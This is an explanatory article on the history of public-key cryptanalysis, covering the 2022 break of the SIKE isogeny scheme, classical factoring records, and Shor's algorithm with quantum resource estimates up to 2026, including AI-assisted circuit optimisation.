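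The best algorithm for large prime fields is still the number field sieve, which runs in L(1/3) time. In 2019, computing a discrete logarithm in a 795-bit prime field took about 3,100 core-years, slightly more than Granger and colleagues used for their 30,750-bit field. Work around 2015 improved the constant c for some fields of intermediate characteristic, but not the exponent 1/3.

Ordinary elliptic curves were also unaffected, even those defined over small-characteristic fields. Points on such a curve have no useful equivalent of small factors, so index calculus cannot be used effectively, and pairings usually transfer the problem to a field too large to attack. Attackers must therefore use square-root methods. In 2016 a team using up to 576 programmable chips took about six months to solve a 117-bit problem on a curve over a field of characteristic 2. Certicom's 131-bit challenges remained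 unsolved in 2026.

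## The SIKE key-exchange scheme, 2022

Ordinary elliptic curves survived the attacks of 2013, but a large quantum computer could break them with Shor's algorithm. Some cryptographers therefore turned to another hard problem in the same area of mathematics, based on *isogenies*, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. The best-known resulting scheme was SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation), which lets two parties agree on a secret key. NIST moved it into the fourth round of its post-quantum contest on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovers a key for any version of SIKE in less than a day on one processor core.

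### Elliptic curves and isogenies

An elliptic curve consists of the solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + x, plus one extra point that acts as zero. A geometric rule adds any two points to give a third. In cryptography the coordinates come from a finite field, so each curve has finitely many points.

An isogeny sends the sum of two points to the sum of their images. For example, replacing x with x + 1/x, and adjusting y to match, turns points of y² = x³ + x into points of y² = x³ − 4x. Since x and 1/x give the same result, the map merges points in pairs, and its *degree* is 2. Its *kernel*, the set of points it sends to zero, consists of the zero point and (0, 0). For the isogenies that matter here, the kernel has as many points as the degree. If the degree is a product of small primes, anyone who knows the kernel can work out the map and the curve it leads to.

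An isogeny of degree 2^216 breaks up into 216 steps of degree 2, so we can picture it as a walk through a network whose nodes are curves and whose links are isogenies. A typical curve has three outgoing links of degree 2 and four of degree 3. SIKE uses a special class of curves called *supersingular*. There are about p/12 of these curves over a field with p² elements, or about 2^430 for a 434-bit prime p. The endpoint of a random walk among them quickly becomes practically independent of the starting point. The *isogeny problem* is to find a path between two given supersingular curves, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general.

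### Two walks that end at the same curve

Damien Robert's 2022 seminar slides, *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time*, illustrate the basic idea of the key exchange with a network of 26 letters. Alice and Bob both start at "a". Alice follows the secret directions 001110 to "w", and Bob follows his own, 101101, to "l". They tell each other where they ended up, and each then repeats their own directions from the other's letter. If the order of the two walks doesn't matter, they arrive at the same letter, while an eavesdropper knows only "a", "w" and "l".

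Jean-Marc Couveignes proposed a scheme like this in 1997, using ordinary curves. According to Castryck (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman*, his paper was rejected and circulated among a few experts, and Rostovtsev and Stolbunov rediscovered the idea in 2006. In 2010 Childs, Jao and Soukharev found a subexponential quantum attack on it, which depends on the walks giving the same result in any order. A year later David Jao and Luca De Feo responded with SIDH (Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman), the exchange at the core of SIKE. SIDH avoids the quantum attack by using supersingular curves. On these curves Alice's directions have no clear meaning once she starts from Bob's curve, so she and Bob have to exchange some extra information.

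SIDH uses a prime of the form p = 2^a × 3^b − 1, where 2^a and 3^b are about equal, and a public starting curve E. The extra information concerns *torsion points*. A point is N-torsion if adding N copies of it gives zero. Every 2^a-torsion point of E is a combination of two public points, P_A and Q_A, and every 3^b-torsion point is a combination of two others, P_B and Q_B. The exchange has four steps.

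1. Alice picks a secret number s below 2^a. The multiples of P_A + sQ_A form the kernel of her secret isogeny φ_A, a walk of a steps of degree 2 that ends at a curve E_A.
2. Bob picks a secret number t below 3^b. The multiples of P_B + tQ_B form the kernel of φ_B, a walk of b steps of degree 3 that ends at E_B.
3. Alice publishes E_A and the images φ_A(P_B) and φ_A(Q_B). Bob publishes E_B and the images φ_B(P_A) and φ_B(Q_A).
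4. Alice computes φ_B(P_A) + sφ_B(Q_A). Because isogenies respect addition, this equals φ_B(P_A + sQ_A), the image of her own secret point, and it tells her how to continue from E_B. Bob continues from E_A in the same way.

Both walks end at the same curve, apart from a change of coordinates, and Alice and Bob derive their key from a number that identifies that curve. In SIKEp434, a is 216 and b is 137, so Bob's secret is a number with 137 digits in base 3. The best earlier attack did not use the extra points. It involved computing walks of half the length from each end and looking for a curve that both sets reached. This takes about p^(1/4) operations, roughly the square root of the number of possible walks.

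### Warnings about the extra points

Researchers distrusted the published images from early on. An eavesdropper in SIDH faces an easier problem than the pure isogeny problem, because the images reveal some information about the secret map. Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, describes the worry that this easier problem could turn out not to be hard even if path-finding stayed hard.

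In 2016 Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti found an attack on anyone who reuses an SIDH secret. The attacker poses as a partner, sends slightly altered points, and learns a little about the secret from whether the exchange still works. SIKE blocked this attack by letting the recipient recompute what an honest sender would have sent. Its designers could therefore treat the attack as a reason to add safeguards around the exchange, and its users could keep long-term public keys.

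The next warning, in 2017, came closer to the eventual break. Christophe Petit showed how an eavesdropper could use the images directly, without tricking anyone, if one party's walk was much longer than the other's. De Quehen and six colleagues, including Petit, extended the attack to many more choices of walk length in 2021. SIKE's two walks were almost equally long, and Castryck's timeline lists both papers as having "no impact on SIKE". Kutas (2022) surveyed this work in *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems* and presented the link between the problem with extra points and the pure isogeny problem as a natural question that was still unsettled.

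There was also some confidence in SIKE. NIST kept it as an "alternate" candidate in 2020. In 2021, Microsoft offered $50,000 to the first team to break a reduced version, and Craig Costello published a paper called *The case for SIKE*. In June 2026, Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* argued that NIST had deferred SIKE for further evaluation, instead of selecting it, because of concerns about the torsion points, and that the process had therefore worked well.

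That is partly fair, since NIST never standardised SIKE, but it makes the warnings sound more specific than they were. They correctly identified the weak component, and a cautious user could have chosen another scheme because of them, but they didn't indicate that balanced walks were also at risk.

### Gluing two curves together

Suppose an attacker guesses the first few steps of Bob's walk and arrives at a curve E₁. If the guess is right, an unknown isogeny φ covers the remaining steps from E₁ to Bob's public curve and sends two known points to the two points that Bob published. If the guess is wrong, almost certainly no such isogeny exists. The attacker needs to tell these cases apart without finding φ.

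Pairings seem a natural tool for this, but they can't rule out wrong guesses of the right degree, because e(φ(P), φ(Q)) = e(P, Q)^d holds for any isogeny φ of degree d. Castryck and Decru call this failure well known and say that, with some imagination, one can see their attack as a refinement of the same approach.

Their test works in two dimensions. The pairs of points with one point on a curve C and the other on a curve E form a two-dimensional object called the *product* C × E, which is a kind of abelian surface. Isogenies also connect abelian surfaces into a network. Castryck and Decru count about p²/288 surfaces in it that are products and p³/2880 that are not, so roughly one in p/10 is a product. With SIKEp434's prime, a walk that starts at a product has a chance of about 2^(−430) of landing on another product at any later step.

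Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem describes exactly when a walk ends at another product. Let γ be an isogeny from E₁ to a curve C, and let φ be an isogeny from E₁ to Bob's curve E_B, where their degrees c and d have no common factor. The pairs (γ(R), φ(R)), for all (c + d)-torsion points R on E₁, form the kernel of an isogeny from C × E_B to a product of two curves. Kani also proved the converse, that every walk of this type between two products comes from such an arrangement.

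The sum c + d appears because every isogeny has a reverse map, and applying the isogeny and then its reverse multiplies each point by the degree. In Kani's arrangement, γ, φ and two companion maps form a 2 × 2 matrix, and combining that matrix with its reverse multiplies every pair of points by c + d. Similarly, for ordinary numbers u and v, multiplying the matrix with rows (u, v) and (−v, u) by its transpose gives u² + v² times the identity matrix.

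Bob has published what φ does to the 2^a-torsion points, so the attacker chooses γ to make c + d equal 2^a. If 2^a is 64 and three of Bob's steps are unknown, d is 27 and c must be 37. The attacker can then write down the kernel without knowing φ and follow the corresponding walk through the network of surfaces. The first step glues C and E_B into a surface that isn't a product, and classical formulas give the later steps. A 3 × 3 determinant at the end equals zero exactly when the surface has split into two curves again, in which case the guess was almost certainly right.

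### From one digit to the whole key

The attacker still has to construct γ. In a real attack, c can have more than 200 bits, and the usual formulas are far too slow if c has a large prime factor. However, the curve y² = x³ + x has a useful symmetry that sends (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i² = −1. Applying it twice gives (x, −y), the negative of the original point, so the symmetry behaves like a square root of −1. For whole numbers u and v, the map u + vi from the curve to itself has degree u² + v². Since 37 = 1² + 6², the map 1 + 6i has the degree needed in the small example, and the attacker can carry it along the guessed path to E₁. SIKE originally started from this curve and later from a neighbouring one, where almost the same trick works.

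With two unknown steps, c would be 64 − 9 = 55, which isn't a sum of two squares. Castryck and Decru get around this by adding an arbitrary step of degree 3 to the end of Bob's walk. The unknown part then has three steps again, and c is back to 37. Suitable values depend only on the scheme's parameters, so Castryck and Decru worked them out in advance for every version of SIKE.

The attacker first guesses several base-3 digits of Bob's secret together, then recovers the rest one at a time. Each remaining digit has three possible values, so two tests are enough. Breaking SIKEp434 takes a few hundred tests in total, whereas a search of all Bob's possible secrets would cover about 2^217. The first guess covers more digits because the degree of the unknown part has to be less than 2^a. For SIKEp751, the largest version, the first guess covers six digits, or 729 possibilities, and took about 14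 of the attack's 20.6 hours.

An attacker who knows Bob's secret can compute the shared key exactly as Bob does. A similar attack on Alice's key uses steps of degree 3 between surfaces.

### Running times and reactions

Castryck and Decru published their program with the paper. The table shows their original running times and those of a version that Giacomo Pope and others had written by 8 August.

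| Version | Digits in Bob's secret | Original program | Pope's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 (Microsoft's challenge) | 67 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 137 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 159 | 2 hours 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 192 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 239 | 20 hours 37 minutes | 1–2 hours |

Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the attack solved the $50,000 challenge in under five minutes, and demonstrated it in a lecture two days after the paper appeared. Most cryptographers couldn't run the attack themselves because the original program needs Magma, an expensive algebra package. Pope's group rewrote the program for SageMath, which is free, so that anyone with a laptop could use it to recover a key.

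By October, recovering a SIKEp434 key took 22 seconds. Part of this speed-up came from an idea of Oudompheng, Petit and Wesolowski. Once the attacker has the right two-dimensional map, they can use it to calculate what φ does to other points, which reveals the rest of the secret without further guesses.

Nobody seriously disputed the attack. The user Doge Protocol (2022) announced it on NIST's forum in a thread titled *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Jao, a co-inventor of SIDH, replied 14 minutes later that the result was legitimate and very impressive. The break left NIST's fourth round with three schemes, all based on error-correcting codes. Some forum members wanted a new call for encryption schemes, partly because SIKE had offered unusually small messages. Dustin Moody of NIST replied on 11 August that the agency had no such plans for the moment.

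Castryck traces the attack to an idea that Decru had two years earlier for constructing a new cryptographic function from isogenies, and says that "destruction was never the intention". Just before posting their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas. The two groups weren't completely isolated, since Castryck and Decru thank Maino for discussions that helped them indirectly, but SIKE would probably not have lasted much longer without Castryck and Decru.

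### A random starting curve

Jao's reply also mentioned a possible repair. The attack used the special symmetry of SIKE's starting curve, so a curve without a known symmetry might stop it. More precisely, the attacker needs to know something about the curve's *endomorphism ring*, the set of all isogenies from the curve to itself (plus the map that sends everything to zero).

Replacing one public starting curve with another doesn't help. Castryck and Decru explain that every known public method of generating a supersingular curve also reveals a path back to a special one, which the attacker can use to build γ. In the repair Costello had described in 2021, Alice generates a random starting curve herself as part of her key and keeps the path secret. Jao cautioned that attacks only get better, and that the attack's dependence on the starting curve might turn out to be spurious.

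The original paper already hinted at an attack that would work on any curve. An attacker can build γ from small steps if c is a product of small primes. Such numbers are rare, but the attacker has some freedom in choosing c. For Microsoft's challenge, Castryck and Decru found that 109 × 2^75 − 119 × 3^47 has no prime factor above 8,297. Using this number would mean guessing the first 20 digits together, with about 3.5 billion possibilities. They thought this approach might lower the security of some versions but didn't expect it to be practical.

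*An attack on SIDH with arbitrary starting curve* (Maino and Martindale, 2022), submitted on 8 August, describes a stronger attack that needs no information about the starting curve's endomorphism ring. The attack was not polynomial-time, but Maino and Martindale expected it to be feasible against Microsoft's challenge on an ordinary computer. They wrote a later version, *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, with Pope, Benjamin Wesolowski and Lorenz Panny. It gives the attack's running time for an arbitrary starting curve as subexponential. Panny and Martindale had both worked on the 2021 warning.

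On 10 August, eleven days after the first attack, Robert published an attack that he proved runs in polynomial time for any starting curve. The running time of the original attack had been heuristic. His paper, initially two pages long, relied on Lagrange's theorem that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares. For example, 55 isn't a sum of two squares, but it is 7² + 2² + 1² + 1². Multiplying points by a whole number is an isogeny on any curve, so an attacker can always build a map of the right degree from four such multiplications. This map acts on four copies of a curve at once, which moves the construction from two dimensions to eight.

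### What survived

Castryck and Decru's method works only if the attacker knows the degree of the secret isogeny and the scheme publishes the images of extra points. Maino and Martindale's attack applies to Séta and B-SIDH, two other isogeny schemes that publish such images. It doesn't apply to CSIDH, a key exchange closer to Couveignes's original idea, or to the signature schemes CSI-FiSh and SQIsign.

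The break didn't affect the pure isogeny problem, which is to find an isogeny between two given curves. Hiroshi Onuki of the University of Tokyo marked this problem as not attacked in his slides for a talk on 4 August, *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* (小貫, 2022). He marked as attacked the problem of finding the isogeny with the help of auxiliary points. The pure problem is equivalent to computing a supersingular curve's endomorphism ring, and it remains hard as far as anyone knows.

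Designers have also tried to repair SIDH by disguising either the published points or the degree. Castryck and Decru listed these variants, M-SIDH and MD-SIDH, among the schemes their attack doesn't apply to. But the variants need much larger primes, so they lose the small messages that had made SIKE attractive.

### Building with the attack

The mathematics that broke SIDH also proved useful for designing schemes. An isogeny whose degree has a large prime factor doesn't break up into small steps, so older methods are slow to evaluate it. Robert's construction embeds the isogeny in a higher-dimensional one that does break up into small steps. The images of a few torsion points therefore describe an isogeny compactly, and a computer can use them to quickly find the image of any other point. Robert (2023) compares this to the standard method of multiplying a point by a large number through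 repeated doubling.

The main beneficiary is SQIsign, a signature scheme from 2020. The signer publishes a curve whose endomorphism ring only the signer knows, and uses this knowledge to answer challenges that would otherwise require solving the isogeny problem. In 2024, Onuki and Kohei Nakagawa published a variant that uses two-dimensional isogenies, and the main version now uses them too. SQIsign's security doesn't depend on the problem that Castryck and Decru solved. The specification SQIsign (2025) says that SIDH relied on an easier variant of the fundamental isogeny problems.

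In 2026 SQIsign is still a candidate for standardization. NIST moved it into the third round of its signature contest in May, and the team published a new specification in September. At the lowest security level, a public key takes 65 bytes and a signature 148, compared with 1,312 and 2,420 for ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Cloudflare reports that verifying a signature has become 20 times faster since 2024, but it still takes about 50 times as long as with ML-DSA, and signing takes 300 times as long. The signing time of the team's submitted software also varies, which could leak information about the key.

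Opinions on SQIsign's security are fairly favourable but guarded. Cloudflare notes that the best known attacks are generic, whereas attacks on lattice schemes have gradually improved. It also warns that isogenies involve a lot of mathematics that an attacker might exploit, and wants the scheme simplified before NIST standardises it. The security proof in SQIsign (2026) relies on a version of the endomorphism ring problem "with hints", rather than the pure problem. These hints differ from the point images that SIDH published, and no known attack uses them. Still, SIDH failed because extra information made a hard problem easy, so the version with hints deserves its own scrutiny.

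## Integer factoring: steady classical records and Shor's quantum algorithm

SIKE and the other post-quantum schemes exist because Peter Shor published a fast quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers in 1994. RSA depends on factoring being hard, because each public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. On ordinary computers, factoring records have grown fairly steadily for decades, even though two important new algorithms were introduced during that time. Shor's algorithm was a much bigger advance than either, but 32 years later nobody has a quantum computer that can run it on a real key.

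### Congruent squares

The fastest general methods for factoring a number N on ordinary computers look for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). If N divides neither x − y nor x + y, then x − y shares a factor greater than 1 with N, and Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors finds it almost instantly.

Dividing 41² by 1649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by 1649 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1649 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. The gcd of 114 − 80 and 1649 is 17, which gives the factorization 1649 = 17 × 97.

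The *quadratic sieve*, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, does this systematically. It computes x² − N for many values of x near √N and keeps the results that are products of small primes, such as 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5². If a prime p divides the result for one x, it also divides the results for x + p, x + 2p and so on, so the program can mark them all without attempting any divisions. Once it has more results than there are small primes, linear algebra always finds a subset whose product contains every prime an even number of times and is therefore a square.

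The quadratic sieve has to split numbers with at least half as many digits as N, and numbers that large are seldom products of small primes. The *number field sieve*, which grew out of a 1988 idea of John Pollard's, works with smaller numbers. It starts from a polynomial f with fairly small coefficients and a whole number m for which f(m) is a multiple of N. For small whole numbers a and b, the program looks at the ordinary number a − bm and its counterpart a − bα, where α is a root of f. It keeps the pairs for which both break up into small factors, then combines them so that the product on each side is a square. Replacing α with m turns the square root on the α side into an ordinary number, and the two square roots serve as x and y.

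### Records from RSA-129 to RSA-250

AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017) tracks the largest number factored with a method that works on all numbers of that size. The record rose from about 20 decimal digits in 1970 to 106 in 1988, then by roughly six digits a year to 232 in 2009. Thirteen new records followed the one from 1988, about half of them in the same year as the previous record or the year after.

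The best-known number in the series is RSA-129, which RSA's inventors published as a challenge in 1977. Volunteers around the world factored it in 1994 with the quadratic sieve. The later records below come from *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by LORIA, a French computer science laboratory.

| Date | Number | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 |
| December 2003 | RSA-576 | 174 |
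| 2 May 2005 | a factor of 11^281 + 1 | 176 |
| 9 May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 |

AI Impacts found that the two largest steps, to 200 and to 232 digits, each equaled about five years of average progress. The 232-digit record came more than four years after the previous one, so by AI Impacts' formula it is a discontinuity of only about one year. The 200-digit record, RSA-200, came a week after the one before it, and the formula gives nearly six years. But computations of this size take months, so the two computations must have overlapped, and the short gap only reflects when each one finished. Both results are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

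Progress has slowed since 2009, with the record growing by 18 digits in just over ten years. The largest factored number LORIA lists is RSA-250, which has 829 bits. The usual RSA key has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits.

### Why new algorithms left the curve smooth

Both sieves take subexponential time. In the notation used for discrete logarithms, the quadratic sieve runs in L(1/2) with c = 1 and the number field sieve in L(1/3) with c ≈ 1.92. The table gives the resulting work in bits, ignoring the correction term that vanishes as N grows, so the figures allow only a rough comparison.

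| Digits in N | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 53 |
| 130 | 60 | 59 |
| 200 | 77 | 72 |
| 232 | 84 | 77 |
| 617 | 146 | 117 |

When the number field sieve was new, it was no faster than the quadratic sieve on numbers that people could factor. The two methods are about equally fast at around 130 digits. RSA-129 was factored with the quadratic sieve, and RSA-130 was factored two years later with the number field sieve. By 232 digits, the newer method saved about 7 bits of computation, about as much as ten years of falling hardware prices. This advantage grew over 15 years as people factored longer numbers, so it never appeared as a jump.

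Measuring records in digits also makes improvements look small. At around 200 digits, each extra digit adds about 0.15 bits of work. A sudden twofold speedup would therefore add about seven digits to the record, or roughly one year of normal progress, and a tenfold speedup would add less than four years.

Spending and hardware also smoothed the growth in record sizes. AI Impacts estimates that the computing used for records grew about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010, while computing per dollar grew perhaps a hundred-thousand-fold. Anyone willing to spend more could have set a larger record at any time. Factoring RSA-768 took the equivalent of almost 2,000 years on a single processor core. Effort was also fairly consistent, partly because RSA Laboratories offered cash prizes for many of the numbers. AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

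### From factoring to periods

Shor's algorithm also produces congruent squares, but from a repeating sequence. If a number a shares no factor with N, the remainders of 1, a, a², a³ and so on after division by N eventually return to 1 and repeat. The number of steps before they first return to 1 is the *period*, r. For N = 21 and a = 2, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and then 1 again, so the period is 6.

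Since a^r leaves a remainder of 1, N divides a^r − 1. If r is even, a^r − 1 equals (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1). In the example, 2³ = 8, so the two terms are 7 and 9, and their product, 63, is a multiple of 21. The factors of 21 are gcd(7, 21) = 7 and gcd(9, 21) = 3.

Some choices of a fail. With a = 4 the period is 3, which is odd. With a = 5 it is 6, but 5³ leaves a remainder of 20, so the second bracket is a multiple of 21 and neither bracket gives a useful factor. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) cites Shor's result that a random choice works at least half the time, unless N is a power of a single prime. A few attempts are therefore enough.

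All of this is easy on an ordinary computer except finding the period r, which can be nearly as large as N. Listing the remainders until they repeat would then take even longer than dividing N by every possible factor.

### How a quantum computer finds the period

A *qubit* is a quantum bit that can be in a combination, or *superposition*, of 0 and 1. A register of nine qubits can be in a superposition of all 512 numbers from 0 to 511. Each number has an *amplitude*, which we can picture as an arrow. Measuring the register returns only one number, with a probability equal to the square of its arrow's length. Arrows that belong to the same number add, so they can reinforce or cancel each other.

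For N = 21 and a = 2, Shor's algorithm goes as follows.

1. Prepare nine qubits in an equal superposition of the exponents e from 0 to 511. Shor's analysis calls for at least N² = 441 values.
2. Compute the remainder of 2^e in a second register. One run of the circuit does this for every exponent in the superposition.
3. Measure the second register. Suppose the answer is 8. The first register is then in a superposition of the exponents that give 8, which are 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 507.
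4. Apply the *quantum Fourier transform* to the first register.
5. Measure the first register, and calculate the period from the result on an ordinary computer.

Without the Fourier transform, the last measurement would return one random exponent, such as 213. The exponents in the superposition are 6 apart, but a single exponent doesn't reveal that spacing. Repeating the whole process wouldn't help much, because the second register would probably give a different remainder, and the exponents would then start from a different number.

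The Fourier transform gives each possible output y a new arrow, which is the sum of one arrow for each of the 85 remaining exponents. The arrow for exponent e points ey/512 of a full turn around. Since neighbouring exponents differ by 6, each arrow is 6y/512 of a turn ahead of the one before. For y = 85 this is 510/512, almost a full turn, so the arrows point in similar directions and add up to a long one. For y = 100 it is about 1.17 turns, so the arrows point in all directions and nearly cancel. The starting exponent rotates all of them by the same angle, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

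The likely outputs are therefore close to multiples of 512/6, which are approximately 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427. If the output is 85, the continued fraction method turns 85/512 into the nearby fraction 1/6, whose denominator is the period. An output of 427 gives 5/6, which has the same denominator. An output of 256 gives 1/2, whose denominator is only a divisor of the period, and 0 provides no information, so the computer may have to run again.

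Step 2 accounts for nearly all of the computation. For an n-bit number, it requires about 2n multiplications with about n² gates each, so the total number of gates grows as n³, which is polynomial.

The same approach finds discrete logarithms. To recover s from the points P and sP on an elliptic curve, the quantum computer calculates uP + v(sP) for a superposition of whole numbers u and v. The result depends only on u + sv, so increasing v by 1 and decreasing u by s leaves it unchanged, and this periodicity reveals s. The method works in any group. Nobody has found a useful period in the lattice problems behind most post-quantum schemes, and a prominent 2024 claim of a quantum attack on them contained an error.

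### Knowledge without a machine

Shor built on work by Daniel Simon, who had just shown that quantum computers can find a hidden period in an artificial problem exponentially faster than ordinary computers. Few people had expected this to matter for cryptography. Gidney and Ekerå estimate that a 1996 circuit design for Shor's algorithm would need 690 billion (about 2^39) Toffoli gates to factor a 2,048-bit number. A *Toffoli gate* flips one bit if two others are both 1, and these gates account for most of the algorithm's work. The number field sieve would need roughly 2^117 operations. The difference of 78 bits would equal 117 years of falling hardware prices, if quantum gates were as fast as ordinary ones and a machine existed to perform them.

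Shor's discovery didn't let anyone factor larger numbers, and ordinary computers have set every record since 1994. At first it wasn't clear that a large quantum computer was possible, because slight disturbances destroy quantum states. In 1995 and 1996 Shor and others found *error-correcting codes* to correct the resulting errors by spreading one reliable *logical qubit* over many unreliable *physical qubits*. These codes work only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, around 1% for the popular *surface code*. Adding physical qubits then makes a logical qubit rapidly more reliable, but it makes the logical qubit less reliable if the error rate is above the threshold.

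### From a billion qubits to under a million

A logical qubit may require more than a thousand physical ones, so early estimates of the size of machine needed to run Shor's algorithm were large. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits running for about a day. Gidney and Ekerå reduced this to 20 million qubits running for eight hours, mostly by replacing groups of multiplications with lookups in precomputed tables and by using more efficient methods of addition. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits with links only between neighbours, an error rate of 0.1% per gate, and a microsecond for each cycle of error correction.

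Gidney (2025) kept these assumptions in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* and estimated that factoring would take about 900,000 qubits. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic with 2,048-bit numbers requires at least 2,048 logical qubits, but in 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed how to use fewer. Their method computes the power modulo thousands of small primes, one after another, and combines the results into an approximate answer that takes up far fewer qubits and is accurate enough to find the period. The method originally took 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion, with about 1,400 logical qubits. He also stored idle qubits about three times as densely.

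Most of the reduction in qubits does not come from the longer running time. Gidney's version takes five days instead of eight hours, but the 2019 design still needed 16 million qubits even with six days to run. Under comparable hardware assumptions, better algorithms and error correction alone halved the number of qubits required about every 15 months between 2012 and 2025. Gidney and Ekerå warned that such estimates are only ballpark figures.

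### The lower estimates of 2026

Elliptic curves are an easier target than RSA for a quantum computer because their keys are shorter, and the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on key length. The number field sieve forced RSA users to adopt long keys, whereas elliptic curves could use short ones because ordinary computers have only generic attacks on them.

A team mostly from Google estimates in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. Their circuits use either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates, and would run in 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the calculation is the same for every key, and a machine that had done that half in advance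 would need only 9 to 12 minutes. An earlier design by Daniel Litinski, for different hardware, needed about 9 million qubits.

Google's team did not publish the circuits, because it thinks detailed improvements to quantum attacks are now too dangerous to share. Instead it published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets others check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on the curve for 9,000 random inputs. Point addition uses more computing resources than any other part of the attack, so the proof supports the gate counts. It doesn't cover the step from logical to physical qubits, which depends on hardware assumptions similar to Gidney's. The paper has since appeared in the journal PRX Quantum, according to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026).

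Much lower qubit counts are possible if distant qubits can interact. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Caltech and the company Oratomic, proposes a machine that stores qubits in single atoms and moves them with lasers. Moving the atoms allows error-correcting codes that pack about 1,200 logical qubits into 4,350 physical ones, plus extra qubits for checking errors. The paper uses Google's gate counts and an error rate of about 0.1%, but it assumes each error-correction cycle takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on superconducting chips.

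| Year | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Type of machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA-2048 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | superconducting grid |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting grid |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | 5 days | superconducting grid |
| 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes | superconducting grid |
| 2026 | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | movable atoms |
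| 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | movable atoms, parallel gates |
| 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms, parallel gates |

The designs near the headline figure of 10,000 qubits would be very slow. At the paper's own rates, the smallest, with 9,739 qubits, would take about two and a half years to break one 256-bit key, and a 13,255-qubit machine would take about 27 years to factor RSA-2048. The faster designs depend on running many logical operations at once and on codes that the group had not yet published. Cain and colleagues call the estimates for these faster designs preliminary. They all own shares in Oratomic, which is building such computers.

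Other designs fall in between. The Pinnacle architecture, also from 2026, would factor RSA-2048 in a month with 98,000 superconducting qubits. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need links to ten others, and that the codes lack extensive simulations and fast methods for decoding errors. They consider a simple grid of half a million qubits more feasible. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) also estimates half a million qubits, but for a machine that uses atoms.

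### The role of AI tools

AI tools contributed to some of these estimates. Cain and colleagues found four of their new error-correcting codes through what an appendix calls an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search", but this description doesn't show how much the search depended on the language model. The new codes are the main reason the estimate is so low.

The clearer case is the public contest described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and Huang, 2026), in which people and AI agents competed on a leaderboard to improve the circuit for point addition on Bitcoin's curve. A program checked each entry and scored it by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July 2026 the participants had reduced the score by 86.1%, to less than half of Google's, with a circuit that used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million Toffoli gates. The contest made the task slightly easier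 by supplying one of the two points as ordinary data, but the organisers also built a version that fits into the full algorithm.

Part of the improvement came from division modulo a prime, the most resource-intensive step in adding two points. The circuits run a version of Euclid's algorithm, record each decision in extra qubits, and replay the record to get the answer. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) explains how the participants merged consecutive rounds and compressed the record to use fewer qubits. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents complemented human judgement.

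Google's decision to withhold its circuits therefore caused little delay. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a design by Initio Intelligence that needs only 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for the whole attack, on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. AI agents also wrote the formalization in *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which covers the attacks on RSA-2048 and on P-256, another common 256-bit curve. Lean is a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof.

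### Existing machines and deadlines

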